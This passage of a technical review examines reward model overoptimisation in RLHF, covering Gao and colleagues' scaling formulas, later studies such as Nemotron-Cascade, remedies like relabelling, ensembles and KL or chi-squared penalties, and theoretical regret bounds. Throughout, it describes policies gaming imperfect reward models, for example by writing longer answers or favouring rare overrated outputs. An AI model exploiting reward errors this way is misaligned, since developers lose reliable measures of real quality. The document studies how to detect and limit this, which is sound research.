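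The best-of-n formula, chosen using values of n up to 1,000, also accurately predicted the results of a later experiment with n up to 60,000.

### Finding the peak of a curve

For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows directly from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Take α = 1 and β = 0.2 as illustrative values. The slope of the gold curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

d = α / (2β) = 2.5

The KL divergence there is 6.25, which corresponds to drawing about 1,400 answers. The gain at the peak is α²/(4β), or 1.25.

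| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve is quite flat around its peak. Drawing 16 answers gives 79% of the largest possible gain, so a developer loses little by stopping well before the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at a KL divergence of 7.4 and the gain is 1.36. Reducing β to 0.4 moves the peak to a KL divergence of 20.1 and raises the gain to 1.79. This 20% reduction in β nearly triples the KL divergence at which the policy starts to get worse, and a developer cannot estimate β directly from a single accuracy figure.

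### Size, labels and held-out loss

Larger reward models let the policy improve further before it declined. With reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same across reward model sizes, and β fell smoothly as size increased. The change from 0.5 to 0.4 above is therefore the kind of difference a larger reward model makes.

More labels also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though Gao and colleagues found no equally tidy formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Repeating the same labels didn't help: four passes through 2,000 comparisons gave a held-out loss of 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 gave 0.655. (Chance is 0.693.)

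"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" hypothesises that two reward models with the same held-out loss will withstand optimisation equally well, whatever combination of size and data produced that loss. If so, developers could use a held-out test to judge how far they can safely optimise. The paper found only weak evidence for this, and its reward models all used the same architecture and learned from the same gold model, whereas reward models from different developers can differ in more ways.

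A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward score, so a KL limit that works for one optimiser can't simply be carried over to the other.

The experiment leaves out failures caused by labelling mistakes, because the gold model is right by definition. When humans provide the labels, a policy can also learn to exploit their mistakes.

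### What later work confirmed and revised

The formula for the reinforcement-learning curve has also fit results outside its original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies it to methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, and uses win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold scores. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

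The effect of the number of labels now has a formula too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from the fact that M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the policy can't learn from them which of the remaining answers are good. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, then

gain ≤ s √(2 min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

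where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever is smaller, the KL divergence or the logarithm, limits the gain. Once the KL divergence exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this limit and risks overoptimisation.

If p is 1, the logarithm rises from 9.9 for 10,000 comparisons to 12.2 for 100,000. Ten times as many labels therefore justify only 2.3 more units of KL divergence and raise the maximum gain by 11%. Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and found R² between 97% and 99%. But their formula describes the gain that a given amount of data can support, so the predicted gain levels off and never falls. The formula helps a developer set a KL limit but doesn't show how badly a policy will do beyond that limit.

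Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, give an example of a judge that would have passed an accuracy cutoff. They trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used the verdicts to train story-writing policies with online DPO, which keeps sampling new pairs from the current policy. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters served as the gold standard. The accuracy test used stories written by people, but during policy training the judges compared stories written by the policy.

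| Judge (4 billion parameters, reasons before its verdict) | Accuracy on human-written stories | Policy's gold Elo at step 460 |
|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | 60.0% | 542 |
| Trained on gold labels | 83.2% | 501 |

The policy trained with the more accurate judge peaked at 803 before it declined. An 80% cutoff would have accepted that judge and rejected the less accurate one, whose policy ended up slightly better.

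Raychev and colleagues also trained judges that give a verdict without reasoning first. These judges were less accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons they produced policies whose scores peaked higher. This finding is less certain because the gold judge also gives verdicts without reasoning and was trained by the same method, so it may favour policies trained with judges like itself. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

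### Nemotron-Cascade

A case from December 2025 shows the same problem in full-scale model development. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at NVIDIA trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. For the stage that used human preferences, the team trained reward models of several sizes on 82,000 pairs and compared them on the original RewardBench. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters, scored 91.98 and the largest, with 72 billion, scored 95.15, so any cutoff up to 91 would have accepted both.

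In policy training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers. Its scores on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark graded by GPT-4, were substantially lower after adjustment for style. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable, ArenaHard scores were the best of all the sizes, and accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition was about 3 points higher.

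Wang and colleagues found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but the highest score didn't guarantee the best policy. They suggest that small differences above 90 mean little on this benchmark, and that how easily a policy can exploit the reward model matters more. Their findings support using a benchmark to reject bad reward models, but not assuming that one scoring 92 is safe to use.

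Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made policy training unstable or caused it to collapse, so the team trained the policy on prompts from the reward model's dataset. It also removed mathematics prompts because they had lowered mathematics competition results by 2%.

With the 7-billion model, they managed to keep training stable for longer by adding techniques one at a time:

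| Techniques used | Best step before collapse | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 |
| The same, with the loss averaged within each answer first | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 |
| The same, with rewards squeezed between −1 and 1 | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 |

The last step raised the plain score and slightly lowered the adjusted one, so some of the extra training may have affected only style. With the 72-billion-parameter model, training was stable without any of these techniques, and the results were as good or slightly better.

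### Accuracy measured again during training

These studies mostly show that the policy got worse, which is only indirect evidence about the reward model's accuracy. Few repeat the accuracy test on the policy's new answers. Stiennon and colleagues did, but accuracy may have dropped partly because people also found those pairs of answers harder to judge.

Ackermann and colleagues tracked the reward model's accuracy continuously, but only in a toy problem where each answer is a point on a plane and the true reward is a known function. A very small network learned the reward from points near the starting policy. As the policy moved away, the network's accuracy on the policy's own points dropped quickly, and the true reward rose and then fell.

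Reward models don't always become less reliable during policy training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's estimated probability of correctness as the reward for a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers compared the reward with an answer key for all 25,600 answers that the policy gave during training. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. Answers became longer, but the added length didn't increase their rewards. The run was short and used questions with definite answers, so it doesn't show that a judge of tone or helpfulness would be equally reliable, or that this judge would still be reliable after 1,000 steps.

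### Fresh labels and retraining

The most direct remedy is to pause policy training, sample new pairs from the current policy and have people label them. The developer can first use the labels to repeat the acceptance test, then add them to the training data and retrain the reward model.

Each repeat takes about as many pairs as the first test. Testing a reward model with 80% accuracy against a 75% cutoff takes about 440 pairs, so four checks take about 1,760. The developer may also have to lower the cutoff if people agree less often on the new pairs.

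Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit of retraining. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, then

gold gain = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, two rounds would raise the gain from 1.36 to 2.30. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add. It also implies that more rounds always help, which they acknowledge can't be true indefinitely.

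*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that, in simulations with a gold reward model, overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most reliable approach, although it gave the optimiser less flexibility. A restart discards any bad behaviour the policy learned from the previous reward model.

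### Getting more from the old labels

Some researchers adapt the reward model to the current policy without buying new labels. Ackermann and colleagues retrain it on the original pairs but give each pair a weight:

weight = (change in the first answer's probability) × (change in the second answer's probability)

If the policy now gives one answer in a pair ten times as often as it did at the start, and the other answer half as often, the pair counts five times (10 × 0.5). This weighting fits the reward model more closely to the kinds of answers that the policy gives now.

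On Reddit summarization, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained this way beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, as judged by a gold reward model. The method also beat PPO when the policies were larger and when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results.

The weights themselves may account for only a small part of the improvement. The method also changes the KL penalty, so that after each retraining it measures distance from the latest policy instead of the initial one. In a single-seed comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The weights also varied little, because the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating. This turns a weight of one million into 1.014.

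A simpler approach is to select old pairs that resemble the policy's current answers. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, tried this with GPT-2 medium, a small, old model, retraining the reward model on 2,000 selected pairs per round. In comparisons judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the resulting policies were preferred 50–59% of the time over a policy whose reward model was trained on 2,000 random pairs, and 36–55% of the time over one whose reward model was trained on 75,000 pairs. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that keeps adapting the reward model to the policy's latest answers during PPO, and reports faster training and better results on new prompts than with a fixed reward model.

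A developer could use the same weights to repeat the acceptance test without new labels, by recalculating accuracy on the old held-out pairs with more weight on those the current policy would be likely to produce. This works only while the policy is still close to where it started. Later, a few pairs would carry nearly all the weight, and reweighting cannot reveal errors on kinds of answers that nobody has labelled.

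### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately on the same task. The developer can use the group's lowest score as the reward, or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. An answer that only one model scores too highly then gets little reward.

The benefit of using the lowest score from several reward models depends on whether the models make different mistakes. If each of five models has an independent 10% chance of overrating a certain kind of answer, all five will overrate it only once in 100,000 cases. If they all learned the fault from the same biased labels, all five will overrate it 10% of the time, and using the lowest score won't help. Aouad et al. cite Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. as evidence that ensembles can reduce overoptimisation. Eisenstein et al. conclude that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

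Ensembles can also warn of problems without human labels. At every checkpoint, the developer can measure how much the reward models disagree about the current policy's answers, and order a new round of labelling when disagreement rises well above its starting level. Low disagreement is weaker evidence that the reward models are still accurate, because models that share a mistake also agree.

### A limit on KL divergence

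A KL limit keeps the policy's answers close to those on which the reward model passed its test. In effect, the developer accepts the reward model only up to a certain KL divergence, then tests it on new answers before raising the limit.

The usual KL penalty may only slow the policy down. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it didn't raise the policy's gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping training sooner. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Wang and colleagues found the penalty effective when training collapsed early, but every run in their table above included it, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement it caused.

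Ackermann and colleagues tested whether tuning the penalty was enough to solve the problem. Tuning improved ordinary PPO, but PPO still didn't match their full method, either in its best gold score or in its gold score at a given KL divergence.

KL divergence also measures how far the policy has moved, but not in which direction. In the example at the start of this section, a policy that gave only the overrated 1% of answers would have a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6, which is less than that of best-of-1,000 sampling. A limit of 5 would allow the policy to fail completely, so a developer still needs to read the policy's answers.

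### Stopping by human evaluation

The last option is to have people compare the policy's checkpoints and stop training when quality no longer improves. This tests the policy directly, so it works even if nobody knows which errors the reward model makes.

Stopping policy training at the right time can matter a great deal. The policy that Raychev and colleagues trained with their reasoning judge fell by 302 gold Elo points from its peak. On the usual Elo scale, the peak checkpoint would beat the later one in about 85% of the gold judge's comparisons. A developer who saved and compared every checkpoint would have avoided most of that drop.

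Small declines are much harder to detect. If people prefer the new checkpoint to the best earlier one only 40% of the time, a developer needs about 150 comparisons for an 80% chance of noticing (with a one-sided 5% test). If they prefer it 45% of the time, the developer needs about 620. A sensible compromise is to run small comparisons often to catch a collapse, and larger ones before a long stretch of further training.

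The evaluators should preferably not be the people who labelled the reward model's training data. If those labellers overrate long answers, the reward model will have learned to overrate them too, the policy will have learned to produce them, and the labellers will probably approve of the result.

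## What does a given error rate guarantee about the policy?

Even a tiny error rate guarantees nothing about the policy unless optimisation is limited, for example by using a small n in best-of-n sampling. Under such a limit, a low enough error rate does guarantee something, but the 20–40% error rates common among preference-trained reward models are much too high. To get a useful guarantee, a developer has to know how large the errors are and whether the optimised policy will favour the answers the reward model misjudges.

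In most of the examples below, the true reward of an answer runs from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect).

### Small errors on every answer

The strongest assumption is that the learned reward is within ε of the true reward on every possible answer. Let A be the truly best answer to a prompt and B the answer with the highest learned reward. A's true reward is at most ε above its learned reward, B's is at most ε below its own, and B's learned reward is at least as high as A's. Together these give

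regret = true reward of A − true reward of B ≤ 2ε

With ε = 0.05, the policy loses at most 0.1. The same argument works for averages over all of a policy's answers, so the bound also covers reinforcement learning, however hard the developer optimises. The bound can't be improved. If A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.4, errors of 0.1 can give both a score of 0.5, and a policy that picks B loses 0.2, the most the bound allows.

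No held-out test can confirm this assumption, because it concerns every answer the policy could give, including gibberish. It is also probably false. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied cases where a policy scores well on an imperfect reward but badly on the true one, and found that the two rewards can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations.

### A small average error

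A developer can estimate the average error on the initial policy's answers. Suppose that the average absolute error there is ε. Best-of-n sampling can choose an answer only if it turns up among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance in a single draw. No answer therefore becomes more than n times as likely, and the average error on the chosen answers is at most nε. The same limit applies to the answers that best-of-n would choose with the true reward. Replacing each ε in the previous argument with nε gives

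regret ≤ 2nε

Regret here means the loss compared with best-of-n using the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.02 and n = 16, the bound is 0.64, which is a weak guarantee. With n = 25, the bound reaches 1, the maximum regret, so it no longer guarantees anything.

A more careful count halves the bound. When different draws score highest under the learned and true rewards, the errors on those two draws add up to at most the total error on all n draws, which averages nε. The bound for 16 answers is then 0.32, and the worst case is not far below it. Suppose 2% of the initial policy's answers are worthless, but the learned reward scores them slightly above all the others, which are perfect. At least one worthless answer appears among 16 draws 28% of the time, so the regret is about 0.28.

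For a verifier, ε is the error rate, because a wrong grade counts as an error of 1 and a right grade as 0. This guarantee therefore applies to a verifier with a 2% error rate on the initial policy's answers. For a preference-trained reward model, pairwise accuracy doesn't provide ε, because comparisons only show which answer is better. The developer would need people to grade single answers on an absolute scale.

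Knowing the root-mean-square error helps more, because this measure gives extra weight to large errors. The sum of two errors is at most √2 times the square root of the sum of their squares, which leads to

regret ≤ √(2n) × root-mean-square error

If the root-mean-square error is 0.02, the bound for 16 answers is 0.11. In the example with 2% worthless answers, the root-mean-square error is 0.14, seven times the average error, and the bound is 0.8.

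### Ranking accuracy alone

Now suppose that the developer knows only the error rate δ on pairs of the initial policy's answers, measured against the true ranking. Among n draws there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each is wrong with probability δ. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of these probabilities. If none is wrong, the top-scored answer is truly the best, so

chance of picking the best answer ≥ 1 − n(n − 1)δ/2

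| Answers drawn (n) | Pairs | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 99.9% | 99% | 75% |
| 3 | 3 | 99.7% | 97% | 25% |
| 4 | 6 | 99.4% | 94% | no guarantee |
| 16 | 120 | 88% | no guarantee | no guarantee |

A reward model with 75% accuracy, which is quite good for human preferences, has no guarantee when there are four or more answers (n ≥ 4). A 90% guarantee with 16 answers requires an error rate below 0.083%. To show this at 95% confidence, the reward model would have to rank about 3,600 test pairs without a mistake, and the test labels would all have to be correct.

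The bound is weak because it allows for the worst arrangement of errors, but such arrangements are possible. For example, a reward model might reverse the order of the best 10% of answers and rank everything else correctly. It would misrank a pair only when both answers are in the top 10%, so δ is 1%. With four draws it would pick the best answer 95% of the time, barely above the guaranteed 94%, and with 16 draws only 51% of the time. This may not matter much, since its choice among 16 draws will usually still come from the top 10%.

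If the errors were independent normal noise, 75% accuracy would give 71% of the possible gain for any n. But a developer can't tell from accuracy alone whether the errors are like this.

### One rare answer

Suppose the initial policy gives a certain worthless answer with probability 0.0001, and the reward model scores that answer above all others but ranks the rest perfectly. Only about one sampled pair in 5,000 contains this answer and a different one, so the reward model's accuracy is 99.98%. A test on 1,000 pairs would miss the fault 82% of the time because it would include no such pair.

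A policy that always gives the worthless answer gets the highest possible learned reward and a true reward of 0. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is

log(1 / 0.0001) = 9.2

This isn't an extreme amount of optimisation. Drawing 27,000 answers and keeping the top one has the same KL divergence.

The same reward model is quite safe for best-of-16. The worthless answer appears among the 16 draws only 0.16% of the time, and the ranking bound guarantees that best-of-16 returns the best answer at least 97.6% of the time.

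A KL penalty helps less than one might expect. When training against the penalised reward has fully converged, the policy gives each answer with probability proportional to

initial probability × e^(score / β)

Suppose all the other answers have the same score and β is 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used. The worthless answer then makes up half of the policy's answers if it scores 0.46 points higher than the others, and 99% if it scores 0.7 points higher. A larger β would prevent this, but it would hold back good answers with high scores just as strongly.

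### Coverage

The rare answer is an extreme case of poor coverage: the optimised policy depends on an answer that the test almost never sampled. Theorists measure coverage by how much more likely a policy makes its answers than the initial policy did. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C = average of π(answer) / π₀(answer), over answers from π

where π₀ is the initial policy. A policy identical to the initial one has a coefficient of 1. One that always gives an answer with an initial probability of 1% has a coefficient of 100, and for the rare-answer policy it is 10,000. A large coefficient therefore means poor coverage.

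The coefficient limits how much the reward model's errors can grow as the policy moves. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

average absolute error under π ≤ √C × root-mean-square error under π₀

With a root-mean-square error of 0.02, the average error on the new policy's answers is at most 0.2 when C is 100. When C is 10,000, the bound is 2, which is useless because errors on a scale from 0 to 1 can't exceed 1.

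A cleverer algorithm can't avoid this dependence on coverage. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, considered every method that samples answers from the initial policy, sees their probabilities and learned rewards, and then returns one answer. For any such method, they proved that there are true and learned rewards for which

regret ≥ ¼ × √C × root-mean-square error

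Here C is the coefficient of the policy against which regret is measured, and the result holds when C is at least 16. With an error of 0.02 and a C of 100, some cases have a regret of at least 0.05, however much computing the developer uses. Lower regret in those cases would require a more accurate reward model or an initial policy that gives good answers more often.

### How many answers to draw

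For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues proved an upper bound on regret made up of two parts. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, and writing ε for the root-mean-square error, it is

regret ≲ C/n + ε√n

C/n is the cost of drawing too few answers, since a good one may not turn up. The other part, ε√n, is the cost of giving the reward model's errors more chances to win. With C = 10 and ε = 0.02:

| Answers drawn (n) | Cost of too few answers | Cost of reward errors | Total |
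|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 400 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 2,500 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These totals aren't guarantees, because the missing constants could be large, but they show why n has an optimum. Huang and colleagues also proved that the regret does grow roughly as ε√n in some cases, so the rise at the bottom of the table isn't just due to a loose bound.

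Even with the best choice of n, the regret bound for best-of-n shrinks only as ε^(2/3). Cutting the reward model's error to one eighth lowers the bound to about a quarter, whereas the best possible method's regret falls to one eighth. Best-of-n matches the best rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if no single answer is much more likely under the comparison policy than under the initial one. This condition is stricter than requiring the ratio of the two probabilities to be low on average. The stricter condition imposes no further restriction when answers are simply right or wrong, because an ideal policy can then raise the probability of every right answer by the same factor.

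### Pessimism

One way to deal with poor coverage is to distrust high scores on answers that the data barely cover, an approach theorists call pessimism.

Suppose that people compared answers A and B 1,000 times and preferred A 700 times. They compared C with A only once and happened to prefer C. The reward that makes these choices most probable puts A 0.85 points above B, but it puts C as far above A as the model allows, because nothing in the data contradicts that single choice. A policy that maximizes this reward will always give C. Even if C's score is wrong, held-out accuracy would hardly drop, because C would be just as rare in the test pairs.

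*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proposes a remedy and analyses it mathematically. The method finds all the reward functions that are reasonably consistent with the comparisons, then picks the policy with the highest average reward under the function least favourable to it. In the example, C could be excellent or terrible, so its worst case is poor, while A's worst case is fairly good.

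They proved that in one problem with only four possible answers, the policy that maximizes the fitted rewards has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons are collected. In contrast, the bound on the pessimistic policy's regret is proportional to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so collecting four times as many halves it.

More generally, the pessimistic guarantee holds when the comparisons cover the answers of a good policy. They needn't cover bad answers, because pessimism steers the policy away from answers with little data. This is much more realistic than requiring small errors everywhere.

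But the proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, which lets the method calculate exactly which weights the data determine. If a neural network must also learn the features, the developer can't run the method as written. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty for moving away from the initial policy can serve a similar purpose, and they see their theory as a justification for the penalty in InstructGPT. Later work casts doubt on whether KL divergence, which InstructGPT uses to measure that movement, is the right penalty for this purpose.

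### Chi-squared instead of KL

The coverage coefficient suggests a different penalty. Since the reward model's errors can grow with √C, a developer could penalise C itself. The usual form is the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = C − 1

The chi-squared divergence penalizes making a rare answer common much more heavily than the KL divergence does. If the policy makes an answer 10,000 times as likely as before, the KL divergence counts this as log 10,000, or 9.2, while the chi-squared divergence counts it as 9,999. The policy that always gives the rare worthless answer would stay within a KL limit of 10 but exceed any sensible chi-squared limit.

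Under a chi-squared penalty, the converged policy multiplies each answer's initial probability by

max{0, (score − λ) / β}

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. (This formula comes from Huang and colleagues, who use half of χ² as the penalty.) The multiplier grows in a straight line with the score, not exponentially. Suppose that the worthless answer scores 1, nearly all other answers score 0, and β is 0.05. With a KL penalty, the policy gives the worthless answer 99.998% of the time. With the chi-squared penalty, it does so 0.2% of the time.

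A KL penalty could also hold the worthless answer to 0.2% if the developer raised β to 0.33. But it would then make a rare answer that scored 0.5 only 4.6 times as likely, compared with 11 times under the chi-squared penalty. The chi-squared penalty therefore lets the policy learn more from moderate differences in score while keeping the same limit on extreme ones.

Huang and colleagues turned this into an alternative to best-of-n that needs no training. Their method draws n answers, calculates λ from their scores, and accepts answers at random with probability proportional to the multiplier. For example, if four sampled answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and β is 0.2, then λ is 0.33 and the method should return them about 0%, 8%, 33% and 58% of the time, while best-of-4 would always return the answer scoring 0.8. With the right β, the method's regret matches the lower bound up to a constant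 factor, and once n is large enough, drawing more answers can't push the regret above its guaranteed limit.

They tested the method on grade-school mathematics problems, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with Phi-3-Mini's ordinary answers:

| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|
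| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The new method prevented best-of-n from making the answers worse with the weakest reward model, but made no clear difference with the two strongest. The comparison favours the new method, because the researchers picked the best β for it but fixed n for best-of-n at a very large number. The right β depends on the reward model's error and on coverage, and a developer normally knows neither.

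### A bound based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues derived a guarantee that starts from a simpler measurement, the correlation ρ between learned and true rewards on the initial policy's answers. Let both gains below be in standard deviations of their own reward. Then for any policy that gives only answers the initial policy could give,

true gain ≥ [learned gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)] / ρ

A ρ of 0.8 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 80% if the errors are normally distributed. At that ρ, if training raises the learned reward by one standard deviation with a χ² of 1, the true reward must have risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5 standard deviations. If the same learned gain came with a χ² of 4, the lower bound would be (1 − 1.2)/0.8, or −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward may have fallen.

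This is a good way to use an imperfect reward model, because a weaker measured correlation means a stricter limit on how far the policy may move, and the developer needn't reject the model. After training, the developer can also check whether the bound is above zero, which would prove that the policy has improved.

Pairwise accuracy doesn't determine the correlation ρ. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward, with a standard deviation of 1, except on a rare worthless answer that it scores at 1,000. That answer adds so much variance that the correlation drops below 0.1, although accuracy is still 99.98%. If the test set happened to miss this answer, the correlation would look nearly perfect. The bound can therefore be unreliable, because it depends on an estimate of ρ that a few rare answers can change drastically.

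Laidlaw and colleagues also tried the penalty in RLHF, using a larger reward model as the true reward. They ran each setting with five random seeds and took the median:

| Penalty | True reward | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared | 16.94 | 0.07 |
| Initial policy, no training | 16.37 | 0.00 |

Using a penalty mattered far more than choosing between KL and chi-squared. The chi-squared penalty gave a slightly higher and more consistent true reward, but the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the spread of the KL runs. The theoretical case for chi-squared is therefore stronger than the experimental one so far.

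### Heavy-tailed errors

How badly a KL penalty can fail depends on how common extremely high scores are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed scores, whose frequency falls at least exponentially as the score rises, from heavy-tailed scores, whose frequency falls more slowly.

They proved that when learned rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an enormous average learned reward while its KL divergence from the initial policy is close to zero. The trick is to give answers with extreme scores, but only rarely. Suppose that a policy raises the share of answers scoring above some threshold t to 10/t. These answers alone then contribute at least 10 to the average score. The table shows the KL divergence that this takes for two kinds of tail:

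| Threshold t | New share of answers above t | KL if the initial share is 1/t² (heavy) | KL if the initial share is e^(−t) (light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0002 | 10.0 |

As the scores become more extreme, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero with the heavy tail but stays near 10 with the light tail. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the initial policy must have almost the same true reward, so almost all of its apparent gain is error.

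Light-tailed errors allow a much better result. Kwa and colleagues proved that if such errors are also independent of the true reward, and there is no upper limit on how good an answer can be, loosening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true reward without limit. However, they say the errors probably aren't independent in practice. For example, independence fails if a reward model overrates long answers and length is related to quality.

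Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions from two public reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, including Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also ran an automated search for text that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best result scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts. Producing that text 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

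These tests are reassuring about the heavy-tail failure, but they cover only two fairly old reward models. A developer can rule out heavy tails by keeping scores within fixed limits, as Nemotron-Cascade did by squeezing rewards between −1 and 1. Fixed limits don't rule out the failure with the rare worthless answer, because that answer needs to score only slightly higher than the others.

### Stopping when the regret is low enough

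All these guarantees are based on how errors in the reward could affect the policy. Some robotics researchers instead estimate the policy's regret directly and stop collecting data once the estimate is low enough. Their robots learn from human demonstrations of the task rather than from comparisons.

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed the calculation. It treats the person's reward function as unknown and assigns a probability to each candidate. Functions under which the demonstrated actions look sensible get a higher probability. The calculation then goes as follows:

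1. Sample many reward functions according to these probabilities.
2. For each one, find the best possible policy and calculate how much worse the robot's policy does.
3. Sort these regrets and read off a high percentile, such as the 95th.
4. Move slightly further up the list to allow for the limited number of samples. With 1,000 samples, the 95th percentile is the 950th value, and a 95% confidence bound on it is the 961st.

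Brown and Niekum suggested that a robot could keep asking for demonstrations until this bound was acceptable. They didn't test that rule, but they tested the bound on 200 simulated navigation tasks. The average bound on the robot's regret was 0.94 after one demonstration, 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine. The bound was at least as high as the true regret 98% of the time. An older bound with a stronger mathematical guarantee would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

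*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) turns the bound into a stopping rule. It divides the regret by the gap between the best policy and a random one, so that 0 means a perfect policy and 1 means one no better than random. A person chooses a limit, such as 0.3, and the robot stops asking for demonstrations when it is 95% confident that its normalized regret is below that limit.

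They compared the regret rule with two simpler rules. One stops when the robot's policy no longer changes. The other, which is close to a held-out accuracy threshold, sets aside some of the demonstrations and stops when the policy matches all of those. In simulated grid and driving tasks, the regret rule nearly always stopped at an acceptable policy and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. Statistical tests found no difference between the regret and held-out rules in how accurately they judged when to stop, so the regret rule's main benefit was less work for the person giving demonstrations.

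Eleven people then tried all three rules with a regret limit of 0.3. They rated the final policies from 1 to 5:

| | Regret bound | Held-out demonstrations | No more change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: share of states demonstrated | 22% | 64% | 45% |
| Grid: rating | 4.31 | 4.00 | 3.47 |
| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 25% | 60% | 69% |
| Driving: rating | 4.15 | 4.00 | 3.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. The held-out rule probably did badly on effort because it set aside useful demonstrations and required the robot to match them exactly. If two routes to the goal are equally short, a robot that takes the one that wasn't demonstrated fails the held-out test even though its regret is zero.

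### Obstacles to using this rule for language models

The biggest obstacle is the amount of computation. The rule requires finding the best policy for every sampled reward function, which is easy on a small grid but would take a separate policy-training run for each sample with a language model. Stiennon and colleagues used 320 GPU-days for their larger summariser. At that rate, 1,000 samples would take 320,000 GPU-days, and the developer would have to repeat the calculation after each new batch of labels.

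Trinh and colleagues also tested a version that needs less computation. It bounds the policy's improvement over an existing baseline instead of its distance from the best policy, so it only has to evaluate two policies under each sampled reward. This would also suit language models better than comparing with a random policy, which would write gibberish and make almost any language model look close to perfect.

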